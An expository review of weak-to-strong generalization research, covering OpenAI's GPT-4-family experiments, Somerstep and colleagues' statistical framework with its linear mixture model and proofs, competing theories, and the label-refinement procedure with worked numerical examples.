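# Transfer-learning and statistical frameworks for weak-to-strong generalization

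## The problem of weak supervision and the statistical model proposed for it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in machine learning when a strong model outperforms the weaker model that supervised its training. Researchers care about it because people may come to supervise models more capable than themselves. Companies steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they preferred. RLHF works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably say whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Reviewers would still give ratings,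 some of them wrong, and the model would learn from the wrong ones too.

OpenAI's team studied the problem experimentally, while Seamus Somerstep and five co-authors at the University of Michigan and IBM took a statistical approach. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Somerstep et al., 2024), written for a safety workshop at ICML 2024, tested their theory on a single task, teaching a model a persona. An expanded version with more tasks, *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2025), appeared at ICLR and later became the third chapter of Somerstep's doctoral dissertation.

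### OpenAI's experiment

In 2023 there was no superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues moved both parties down a level. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor and a large one took the place of the superhuman system. All the models came from the GPT-4 family in raw pretrained form, meaning that they had learned to predict text and nothing else, and the computing power that went into them spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task the team did three things:

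1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*, and its answers are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do the task. This is the *strong ceiling performance*.

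The three numbers combine into one measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, and the student gets 75% but would have reached a ceiling of 90% by training on correct answers, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points and its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

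Plain weak-label training worked fairly well on 22 standard language datasets, which the team recast as yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a much smaller and earlier OpenAI model, it typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were less consistent, with almost no recovery from the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. The poorest results came from reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students there recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is a concern because RLHF uses a reward model to turn human ratings into a training signal, which makes this task the closest of the three to the practical problem.

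Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on these results. Their most successful method was an auxiliary confidence loss, which changes the training objective to reinforce the student's own confident predictions even where they contradict the weak label. In effect, the student trains on a blend of the teacher's label, with weight 1 − α, and its own prediction rounded to a firm yes or no, with weight α. For the largest students, α reaches 0.75. On the language tasks, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. (The paper's introduction compares the 80% with the figure of about a half, but the starting point was lower for this widest gap.) The method did slightly worse than plain training for small students. It also needs an estimate of how many answers should be "yes", which makes it practical only for classification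 with few categories, not for free text.

A second remedy, bootstrapping, uses a chain of increasingly large models, each providing labels to train the next. It helped in chess, but made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the team got better results by first training on ordinary text prediction with the chatbot answers, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 points of PGR.

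A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and score a PGR of zero, so it is not obvious why a student should beat its teacher. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this overfitting on reward modelling. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy first rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR there and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct answers, which a real supervisor lacks. They also found that larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so, which means that part of the students' success comes from imitating the teacher imperfectly.

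Future systems may reproduce human errors more easily than the students in this experiment reproduced their supervisors' errors. The students had never practised imitating small language models, whereas a future system will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results could be too optimistic. The other reason is that the pretraining data probably contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks in some form, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out. Pretraining data would not contain such examples of superhuman knowledge.

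### What counts as success

PGR compares the student's score with its teacher's and with a ceiling, but leaves out the strong model's score before fine-tuning. Suppose that, in the example above, the large model already got 80% right when given only a description of the task. Training on weak labels then lowered its accuracy by five points, yet PGR is still 0.5. Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only when the student also beats a version of the strong model that had no weak supervision. They add that OpenAI's team did not compare the strong model's performance before and after fine-tuning.

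In the OpenAI paper, Burns and colleagues prompted models on seven of the language tasks without fine-tuning them. The prompt either only described the task (zero-shot prompting) or also included five worked examples (five-shot prompting). Small models did badly both ways, but for the largest models, five correct examples rivalled full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Replacing the correct labels in the prompt with weak ones lowered accuracy. Even so, for the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat fine-tuning on them, and only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. This matters for what follows because it means that a large model can sometimes perform better with a weak teacher's answers in its prompt than after training on them.

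For those language tasks, the OpenAI paper reports the zero-shot scores but draws no conclusion about how the weakly trained students compare with them. An appendix does make this comparison for chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the untrained model of the same size and so failed the stricter test. The objection still applies to the headline measure, PGR, which ignores the untrained model, so a reader who sees only PGR would not learn of those failures.

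Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A raw pretrained model does not readily follow instructions, so its untrained score depends heavily on the prompt, and leaving that score out of the main measure is understandable. Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, chat assistants that already answer questions well and that training on weak labels could make much worse. For anyone deciding whether to do such training, the stricter baseline of the untrained model's score is surely the relevant one, because they can always choose not to train. That baseline needs some care when the task is a new style of answering. An untrained model scores near the bottom on a style it wasn't asked for, so beating it is easy, and the real test is whether the content of the answers stays as good as it was.

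*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses OpenAI's reference points, reporting the weak performance and the strong ceiling alongside its competing training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues sensibly include an untrained model with a carefully optimized prompt among their baselines and score it by PGR too. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's model Claude, then found a method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions,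 which were much poorer for code. When they tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise. A high PGR for one pair of models is evidently a poor guide to the PGR for another, and results depend a good deal on what the strong model can do before training.

### Latent concepts and in-context learning

The statistical account starts from that prior ability. It treats weak supervision as a case of transfer learning, which adapts a model or dataset from one task, the source, to a related task, the target. Somerstep and colleagues define the source as the strong model's current way of answering and the target as the way it would answer if perfectly aligned to what its developers want. Both involve the same questions and differ only in the answers. In an ordinary transfer problem, the statistician has at least a few correct examples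 from the target, but here the statistician has only a weaker model's attempts at them.

To describe the source, they borrow a theory of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3, which nobody had trained to learn from examples, rates "Polish" as the most likely next word.

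Their explanation is that every document in the training data has a latent concept, an unobserved variable that fixes what sort of text it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with, and a prompt full of examples sets off the same inference. In symbols,

p(answer given prompt) = Σ p(answer given concept and prompt) × p(concept given prompt)

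where the sum runs over all concepts. The last factor is a Bayesian posterior, that is, the probability of each concept after taking the prompt into account. As examples accumulate it piles up on one concept, and from then on the model answers as though someone had told it the task.

Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial text from hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states generates the words. The proof requires the concepts to be distinguishable, meaning that each example must give more information about the right concept than the unnatural layout of the prompt destroys. They also trained small networks on similar synthetic data. The networks learned in context, and the latent-concept structure of the data was crucial to this ability. This leaves open whether the web text used to train commercial models is similar enough for the theorem to apply.

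Two later papers bring the idea closer to ordinary statistics. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the examples in a prompt as independent, so the posterior for a concept is its prior probability times the likelihood of each example under it. In *Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models*, Pathak and colleagues (2024) study data from a mixture of linear functions. They prove that there is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that computes exactly the average a Bayesian would, weighting each function by its posterior probability. The proof does not show that training on human text produces such a transformer.

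### The model and its assumptions

Somerstep and colleagues model this setup in about the simplest form that still includes a weak teacher. A query X is a list of d numbers, and an answer is a single number. Each concept is a linear function. Under concept k, the answer to X is βₖᵀX (the sum of each number in X times the matching coefficient in βₖ) plus random noise of variance σ². The strong model has K such concepts and follows concept k with probability αₖ. The developers want only one of them, written here as β∗.

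| Part of the model | Definition | Pirate example |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the strong model's answers Y today | a mixture of K concepts, centred on βₖᵀX with weights αₖ | mostly plain, accurate answers |
| Target: the answers wanted | centred on β∗ᵀX, variance σ² | accurate answers in a pirate's voice |
| Biased teacher: weak answers Y′ | centred on βʷᵀX, variance σ² | pirate's voice, with errors that lean one way |
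| Noisy teacher: weak answers Y′ | centred on β∗ᵀX, variance σ² + σ′² | pirate's voice, with scattered errors |

Training directly on a biased teacher's labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Unlike random noise, which averages out over many labels, the bias stays the same however many labels the teacher provides.

In one experiment, the researchers told small chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, to answer every question in the style of a pirate, even when they did not know the answer. This instruction almost guarantees the style but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Asked whether "tope" or "rope" is a species of fish, one weak model correctly chose tope but said its scales were as shiny as a chest of gold doubloons, although the tope is a greyish shark. The strong model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was never told to talk like a pirate and had to learn the style from the weak answers.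 Ideally, it would learn the style without the errors. In one case where the researchers trained it directly on answers from another small model, Falcon-7B, it learned both, explaining in pirate style that porcupines attack by shooting their quills, which they cannot do. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave that answer 8.25 out of 10 for style and 3.15 for content.

In this model, in-context learning is a matter of updating the weights. After examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the new weight on concept k is proportional to

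αₖ × exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − βₖᵀxⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so a concept loses weight whenever its predictions miss the labels. Suppose that a strong model has only a plain concept, with weight 0.9, and a pirate concept, with weight 0.1. Let σ² be 1, and let the two predictions differ by one unit on every query. Each label that falls exactly on the pirate prediction multiplies the odds in its favour by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten such labels the weight on the pirate concept has gone from 10% to 94%, and nothing about the model's knowledge of the world has changed.

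The approach depends on two assumptions. The first is that the target lies in the convex hull of what the strong model can already do, meaning that some weighted average of its existing functions gives the wanted answers. This holds automatically in the mixture above, because all the weight can go on β∗. The teacher then only has to indicate which concept is wanted, since the student already has the skill. Burns and colleagues had the same intuition when they wrote that the supervisor need only elicit knowledge the strong model already has. The assumption is easy to accept for pirate talk, which any large chat model can produce on request, but by definition it excludes cases where the teacher has something new to teach.

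The other assumption is that the teacher's error does not point toward another concept. If a query's components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a biased teacher's labels fit concept k better the closer βʷ is to βₖ. When the concept vectors have equal length, the wanted concept fits the labels better than concept k exactly when βʷ·β∗ is larger than βʷ·βₖ. Somerstep and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the concept vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and that the teacher's vector is orthogonal to every concept except the wanted one.

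For example, suppose the plain concept is (1, 0, 0) and the target, the pirate concept, is (0, 1, 0). Teachers at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) are equally far from the target. The first makes large errors, but they lie in a direction that belongs to neither concept. Its labels fit the pirate concept better, so a strong model trained on enough of them will converge to that concept. The second teacher's labels fit the plain concept better, so the strong model will converge to the wrong concept, and its confidence will grow with the number of labels.

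The assumption that concepts are at right angles to each other is mainly a convenience. Real concepts overlap a great deal, since a correct answer in plain English and one in pirate talk agree on the facts. The condition on the direction of the error matters more, and it is harder to check for human supervisors than for small models that talk like pirates. People who rate answers may, for example, prefer the ones that flatter them. A capable model can also produce flattery on request, so the error in those ratings would point toward a concept the model already has.

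## Why training directly on weak labels carries over their errors

In the linear model described above, the teacher and the strong model are both wrong on average. The biased teacher's labels centre on βʷ. The strong model's answers centre on βˢ, the average of its concept vectors weighted by how often it follows each one. Somerstep and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the teacher's labels produces a blend of βʷ and βˢ rather than the target β∗.

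### The proof

The fine-tuned model is the β that minimises

Σ (yᵢ′ − βᵀxᵢ)² + η‖β − βˢ‖²

where the first part penalises disagreement with the weak labels yᵢ′ and the second penalises distance from the original model. This pull toward the original model, with strength η, reflects the fact that fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's weights, and only for a few passes through the data. RLHF often includes a penalty of this kind explicitly. (The definition in the paper's main text has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away from where it started. The appendix has the plus sign, and the proof needs it.)

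Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution. With queries scaled so that XᵀX is the identity matrix, its average over the noise in the labels is

E[β̂] = γβʷ + (1 − γ)βˢ, where γ = 1/(1 + η)

With no pull, γ is 1 and the student copies the teacher, while a very strong pull brings γ close to 0 and leaves the student almost unchanged. Scaling the queries differently changes γ, but the result is still a blend of the teacher and the original student.

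The proof measures error as the squared distance between parameter vectors. (For queries spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the average squared error of the predictions is a third of this.) Subtracting β∗ from the blend and expanding the square gives

γ²‖βʷ − β∗‖² + (1 − γ)²‖βˢ − β∗‖² + 2γ(1 − γ)(βʷ − β∗)·(βˢ − β∗)

The first two terms are the teacher's error and the source's error, each shrunk by its share in the blend. The two errors could cancel only if they pointed in opposite directions, which would make their product in the last term negative. Assuming the concepts are at right angles and the teacher's error points toward none of them, this product equals (1 − α∗)(1 − βʷ·β∗), where α∗ is the weight that the source already gives to the wanted concept. Neither factor can be negative, so the errors never cancel. Random scatter in the labels only adds to the total, so the expression is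 a lower bound on the expected error. The published bound, Proposition 3.2, has half of the last term because the proof drops a factor of 2, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

Suppose the strong model has two concepts, the target at (1, 0, 0) and another at (0, 1, 0), and follows each half the time. The teacher is at (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| | Position | Squared distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
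| Teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Source average | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Best blend of the two (γ = 1/3) | (0.53, 0.33, 0.27) | 0.4 |
| Closest point to the teacher in the convex hull | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.08 |

The best blend halves the teacher's error but cannot reduce it further. Finding that blend would also require knowing the target, because the value γ = 1/3 cannot be inferred from the weak labels.

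Training on weak labels can still help, because the proposition rules out only a consistent estimator, one whose error goes to zero as the number of labels grows. In this example, every blend with some pull toward the source beats the teacher. Every blend with γ below 2/3 also beats the untrained source, and so passes the stricter test that Somerstep and colleagues propose. How much the strong model gains depends on how good it was before training. If it already followed the target concept 90% of the time, its error would be 0.02, and any amount of training on this teacher's labels would make it worse.

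With a noisy teacher and η = 0, the student is unbiased but less efficient. If the teacher's extra noise σ′² is three times the ordinary noise σ², the student needs about four times as many weak labels as it would correct labels to reach the same accuracy. Pulling the student toward the source would add some bias, but only from the source.

Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the biased case with a request for words that rhyme with "instruct". The original GPT-3.5-Turbo answered with a list that began "conduct, construct, destruct". After training on Falcon-7B's pirate answers, the model wrote a pirate greeting and a statement that it would be instructing the user to come up with rhymes, but it gave no rhymes.

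### Removing the error with the convex hull

The blend in the example has a third coordinate of 0.27, which comes entirely from the teacher because neither of the strong model's concepts uses that direction. A learner with access to the concepts could identify this part of the labels as an error and discard it.

Proposition 3.4 makes this precise. Each concept gives a list of predictions for the n training queries, and the convex hull contains every weighted average of those lists. The learner replaces the weak labels with the closest point in the hull. If the true answers also lie in the hull, the average squared error of the new labels is at most

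(1/n) E[max (ε′·θ)²]

where ε′ is the list of the teacher's errors and θ ranges over directions of length one that lead from the true answers further into the hull. Only the part of the teacher's error that points in such a direction can survive. The proof uses a basic fact about closest points in convex sets: the line from the closest point to the weak labels makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the closest point to anything else in the hull, including the true answers.

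In the example, the hull is the segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the point on it closest to the teacher is (0.8, 0.2, 0). The error falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

The paper adds that the bound is much smaller than the teacher's own error. This is usually true of scattered noise, because a handful of concepts covers few of the possible directions across thousands of queries. For a consistent bias, it depends on the bias's direction. Moving the teacher to (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves its error at 0.8, but the error now points toward the other concept. The closest point in the hull is then (0.4, 0.6, 0), with an error of 0.72, so the projection removes only a tenth of the error. The model's assumptions exclude such a teacher.

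The result shows that the weak labels and the strong model's knowledge together contain enough information to do much better than the blend. The procedure is unusable in practice because nobody can list a language model's concepts or compute their predictions one by one, and Somerstep and colleagues call it an analogy. The projection also cleans only the labels on the training queries, so the learner would still have to fit a model to them.

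### Theories in which weak-label training helps

Other theorists reached more favourable conclusions in the same year. The closest in its mathematics is the work of Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that pretraining gives each model a representation, a fixed way of turning a query into a list of features, and that fine-tuning fits a simple function on top of it. The strong model picks, from the functions available to it, the one closest to the teacher's labels. Its remaining disagreement with those labels is the *misfit*. Their main theorem says that

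student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

with every quantity an average squared difference. In other words, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

The theorem holds for any teacher, provided the student's set of functions is convex and contains the true function. The set is convex whenever fine-tuning adjusts only a network's last linear layer. The proof uses the same right-angle argument as Proposition 3.4. In the triangle formed by the truth, the teacher and the student, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance between truth and teacher is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student in the example is restricted to the hull, it lands on (0.8, 0.2, 0). Its squared distances from the truth and the teacher are 0.08 and 0.72, which add up to 0.8, the squared distance between truth and teacher.

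The two papers use the same geometry but differ in what the student can learn. In Charikar and colleagues' paper, the student is restricted to a set of functions that may not include the teacher's, so fitting the teacher's labels projects the teacher's function onto that set. In the proof of Proposition 3.2, the student can choose any β. Without a pull toward the source, it copies the teacher exactly. The misfit is then zero, as are both the gain the theorem guarantees and the actual gain.

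Whether a real student can copy its teacher depends on how it is trained. A linear layer trained on frozen features often can't reproduce another network's mistakes, but a large model probably can if all its weights are fine-tuned for long enough. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves in a lemma that even a student with frozen features can fit almost any set of weak labels with training error close to zero under certain conditions, including light regularization.

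Charikar and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data, with a two-layer network as teacher and an eight-layer network as student. Over 100 tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The match was looser on three datasets of the physical properties of molecules, where the student was a 12-layer transformer and the teachers were two-layer transformers of various widths. On one of these datasets, Lipop, the student's error exceeded the formula's prediction (the teacher's error minus the misfit) for all eight teachers, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. A second theorem allows for such gaps by adding terms for a student that cannot exactly represent the true function and for a limited number of labels. Still, the teacher with the lowest predicted student error produced the best student, which suggests that the formula could be used to choose between teachers,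 though this requires some correct answers to estimate each teacher's true error.

A large misfit is a sign of improvement only under the theorem's conditions, because a student too limited to learn the task will also disagree with its teacher. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The smaller network then learned the better representation, and the student's disagreement with its teacher measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

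Their theorem covers numerical predictions with squared error. For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct its teacher's labels. In its example, the teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student that works from a pretrained representation of meaning tends to give the same label to a review and its paraphrases. Suppose the teacher labels a negative review positive because it calls the film an incredible waste of time. The teacher will label many paraphrases of that review correctly, so a student that copied the mistake would have to get those paraphrases wrong too, or give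 different labels to reviews that mean nearly the same thing.

Their bound turns on a number c, the *expansion*, which measures how well groups of correctly labelled reviews connect to wrongly labelled ones. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, it reads

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate. Without any expansion the bound is the trivial one, in which the student's disagreement simply adds to the teacher's errors. The more expansion there is, the more of the teacher's error the bound takes away.

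On film reviews that contained the key words, the student improved on the teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones. The teacher mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews, where measured expansion was high (0.85), and the student mislabelled only 4%. The teacher mislabelled 33% of the positive reviews, where expansion was lower (0.50), and the student did slightly worse, at 35%. These results are from the worst of five training runs. In both cases, a tighter version of the bound indicated whether to expect an improvement. On reviews with neither word, for which the student had no labels, it mislabelled 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing. The expansion figures are estimates because the worst-connected group is too hard to compute exactly.

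Somerstep and colleagues reply to this type of argument that a language model's outputs are generally continuous and don't fall into well-separated classes. In their linear model, a biased teacher's error barely changes between similar queries, so the neighbours of a wrong label are wrong by nearly the same amount and can't correct it. The reply is convincing for a consistent slant in tone or quality. It's weaker for factual mistakes, because a teacher can get one question plainly wrong and still answer a rephrased version correctly.

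*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) has a more surprising result, because its student can represent the teacher exactly and fits every weak label. The teacher is barely better than a coin toss, yet the student's accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows. This is possible because the student has far more features than labels, so many functions fit the labels perfectly. Training selects the one with the smallest weights, which relies most on the features that pretraining has made prominent. If the true signal is among these features, the student learns it, while the teacher's errors spread thinly over a huge number of minor features and hardly affect new predictions.

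Wu and Sahai present their result as a case where naive fine-tuning succeeds, in contrast to Somerstep and colleagues. The two results conflict less than this suggests, partly because they cover different amounts of data. Wu and Sahai's theorem requires enough weak labels but also limits their number, and they expect the student to imitate its teacher once labels far outnumber features. Proposition 3.2 covers that case, since it fixes the number of features and allows unlimited labels. Wu and Sahai's student also has to get only the sign of each answer right, whereas the linear model penalises any error in the answer's size.

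### When more training does harm

The blend also illustrates overtraining. In the linear model with uncorrelated queries, gradient descent moves the student in a straight line from the source toward the teacher, so γ measures how far training has gone. In the example, the student's error starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 a third of the way, and then rises to 0.8 as the student becomes a copy of its teacher. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their reward models' accuracy.

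*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same pattern in a small neural network and explains where the early gain comes from. Its artificial data contain easy signals, which both models can learn, and hard signals, which only the student can. Some examples contain both, and the student learns the hard signal from these because the teacher labels them correctly using the easy one. The teacher guesses on examples with only a hard signal.

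The result then depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with a teacher that was 85% accurate, a student trained on 75 examples memorised them and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000 examples, it also fitted the labels perfectly but ended up clearly better than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on and then got worse as training continued. Oh and colleagues prove that in this last case the student at some point gives the true answer even for training examples whose labels are wrong. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. They explain that once the student has fitted the other examples, the wrongly labelled ones come to dominate the training signal because the student still disagrees with their labels. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000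 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The trend fits the theory, although results varied between runs by up to 4 points.

The student must also have learned enough in pretraining to outperform its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on labels from a teacher model of about one billion parameters to predict which chatbot answers people find more helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform the teacher. Later ones did, and the gains then levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, about 90% of the variation in the final results was accounted for by how easily a linear classifier could detect the relevant distinction in a snapshot's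 internal activity.

These students had a good chance of resisting their teacher's errors, because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on frozen features, for a single pass through the data. This is close to the setting of Charikar and colleagues. In their synthetic experiments, where the student could match the teacher exactly, Yao and colleagues trained for much longer. A well-prepared student quickly outperformed its teacher, but its error then gradually rose back toward the teacher's level.

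## Label refinement: the procedure, its guarantee and the error that remains

Label refinement uses prompts to keep the labels in the convex hull of the strong model's concepts, because projecting the weak labels onto the hull directly would require a list of those concepts, which nobody has. Every answer the strong model gives comes from one of its own concepts, so its answers stay in the hull. Examples in the prompt change how much weight each concept gets.

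### The procedure

Somerstep and colleagues set out the basic version as Algorithm 1, which supplies the labels for a final round of fine-tuning:

1. Choose some of the weakly labelled questions as examples and set the others aside.
2. For each remaining question, give the strong model a prompt with the examples followed by that question, and record its answer. Ignore the teacher's answer to that question.
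3. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers.

One question in the pirate experiment was who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon-7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other weak answers in its prompt as examples, correctly answered Paul Newman in the same style. It took the style from the examples and the fact from its own knowledge. After fine-tuning on such answers, the model uses the style without needing examples.

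In the linear model, the examples change the concepts' weights through the Bayesian update described earlier. To answer a new question x, the strong model picks concept k with probability equal to its updated weight and gives an answer centred on βₖᵀx. The teacher's vector βʷ affects which concept the model picks but never enters the answer itself, whereas weak-label training makes βʷ part of what the student learns. (The paper's main text leaves out the division by 2σ² in the update. The appendix includes it, as do the calculations below.)

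The strong model has no indication that the examples contain errors, so it treats them as correct and could in principle infer the wrong concept. Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which it infers the right one.

### The guarantee

Suppose that the prompt contains m weak examples and that the strong model relabels n questions. Fitting a linear function to the n new labels, with no pull toward the source, gives an expected error of at most a constant times

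dσ²/n + Σ (αₖ/α∗) e^(−mρ)

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts and ρ depends on the teacher:

- biased teacher: ρ = (βʷ·β∗)² / 36σ²
- noisy teacher: ρ = 1 / 16(σ² + σ′²)

The dσ²/n term is ordinary estimation error. It comes from estimating d coefficients from n noisy answers, and it would be there even if every label were correct. It is easy to reduce, because the strong model can relabel as many questions as the developers have. Relabeling doesn't use the teacher's answers to those questions, so the teacher only needs to label the examples in the prompt.

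The sum is the error from weight left on wrong concepts. It shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer, though a wrong concept with a large initial weight takes more examples to overcome. A weaker teacher also increases the number of examples needed. If βʷ·β∗ falls by half, ρ falls to a quarter and the prompt needs four times as many examples. Quadrupling the teacher's total noise has the same effect. Neither weakness leaves a permanent error, so refinement is consistent if m and n both grow without limit.

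In the running example, the target (1, 0, 0) and the other concept, (0, 1, 0), start with equal weight, and the teacher is at (0.6, 0, 0.8). With noise variance σ² = 1, each weak label changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in favour of the target by an average of

(‖βʷ − βₖ‖² − ‖βʷ − β∗‖²) / 6 = (2 − 0.8) / 6 = 0.2

The factor of 6 is the product of 2, from the Bayesian update, and 3, from averaging over queries spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, after 5 examples and e⁴, or about 55 to 1, after 20. After 20 examples, the average refined label is about (0.98, 0.02, 0), much closer to the target than the projection's (0.8, 0.2, 0). The projection stops at the blend of concepts nearest to the teacher, while the Bayesian update keeps moving toward the single concept that fits best.

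These odds ignore sampling variation, which is large here. One label's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.93, so the total after 20 examples averages 4 with a standard deviation of 4.2. Roughly one set of 20 examples in six would favour the wrong concept. With 100 examples, about one set in sixty would. Algorithm 1 puts the same examples in every prompt, so an unlucky set would push all the refined labels in the same wrong direction. Drawing new examples for each question would prevent one unlucky set from affecting every label.

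The theorem has to cover unlucky sets too, which is partly why its rate is so much slower than 0.2 per example. In this case ρ is 0.6²/36, or 0.01, and e^(−mρ) only falls to 5% after about 300 examples. (The 36 is rough. The proof assumes that a certain quantity never exceeds 2, but in this example it can reach 5.6.)

The exponential rate also depends on the strong model updating its weights as a Bayesian would. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models update this way by checking the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. They found violations in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian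 learning requires, and Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The order of the examples also affects accuracy, although a Bayesian who treated them as independent would ignore it. When Xie and colleagues reordered the same four examples in prompts for a small transformer, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. This evidence counts more against the rate in Theorem 4.3 than against refinement itself, because refinement only requires that the examples move the model toward the wanted concept.

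### Teacher errors that resemble another concept

If the teacher is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, each example lowers the log-odds by 0.067 on average, so a longer prompt makes the result worse.

| Examples in prompt | Odds with teacher at (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Error of refined labels | Odds with teacher at (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Error of refined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0.5 | even | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 for the target | 0.14 | 1.4 to 1 against | 0.68 |
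| 10 | 7.4 to 1 for | 0.03 | 1.9 to 1 against | 0.87 |
| 20 | 55 to 1 for | under 0.001 | 3.8 to 1 against | 1.25 |

(The errors are squared distances from the target, again ignoring sampling variation.)

With the teacher at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the error after refinement approaches 2, the squared distance between the two concepts. Training directly on this teacher's labels would leave an error between 0.5 and 0.8. Refinement is therefore the riskier method when the teacher's errors lean toward another concept, because it replaces the target concept with that one completely.

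The assumptions behind Theorem 4.3 are stricter than necessary because they rule out any lean toward another concept. A teacher at (0.8, 0.6, 0) also leans toward the wrong concept, but its labels still fit the target better. Each example adds 0.067 to the log-odds for the target, so the odds take 60 examples rather than 20 to reach 55 to 1.

An appendix extends the result to the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. The refined answer converges to the target if the teacher's text separates the concepts enough to outweigh the blurring caused by the teacher's weakness and by the breaks between examples, but the appendix gives no rate of convergence. This version also has to assume that the teacher's text does not look as though it came from another concept.

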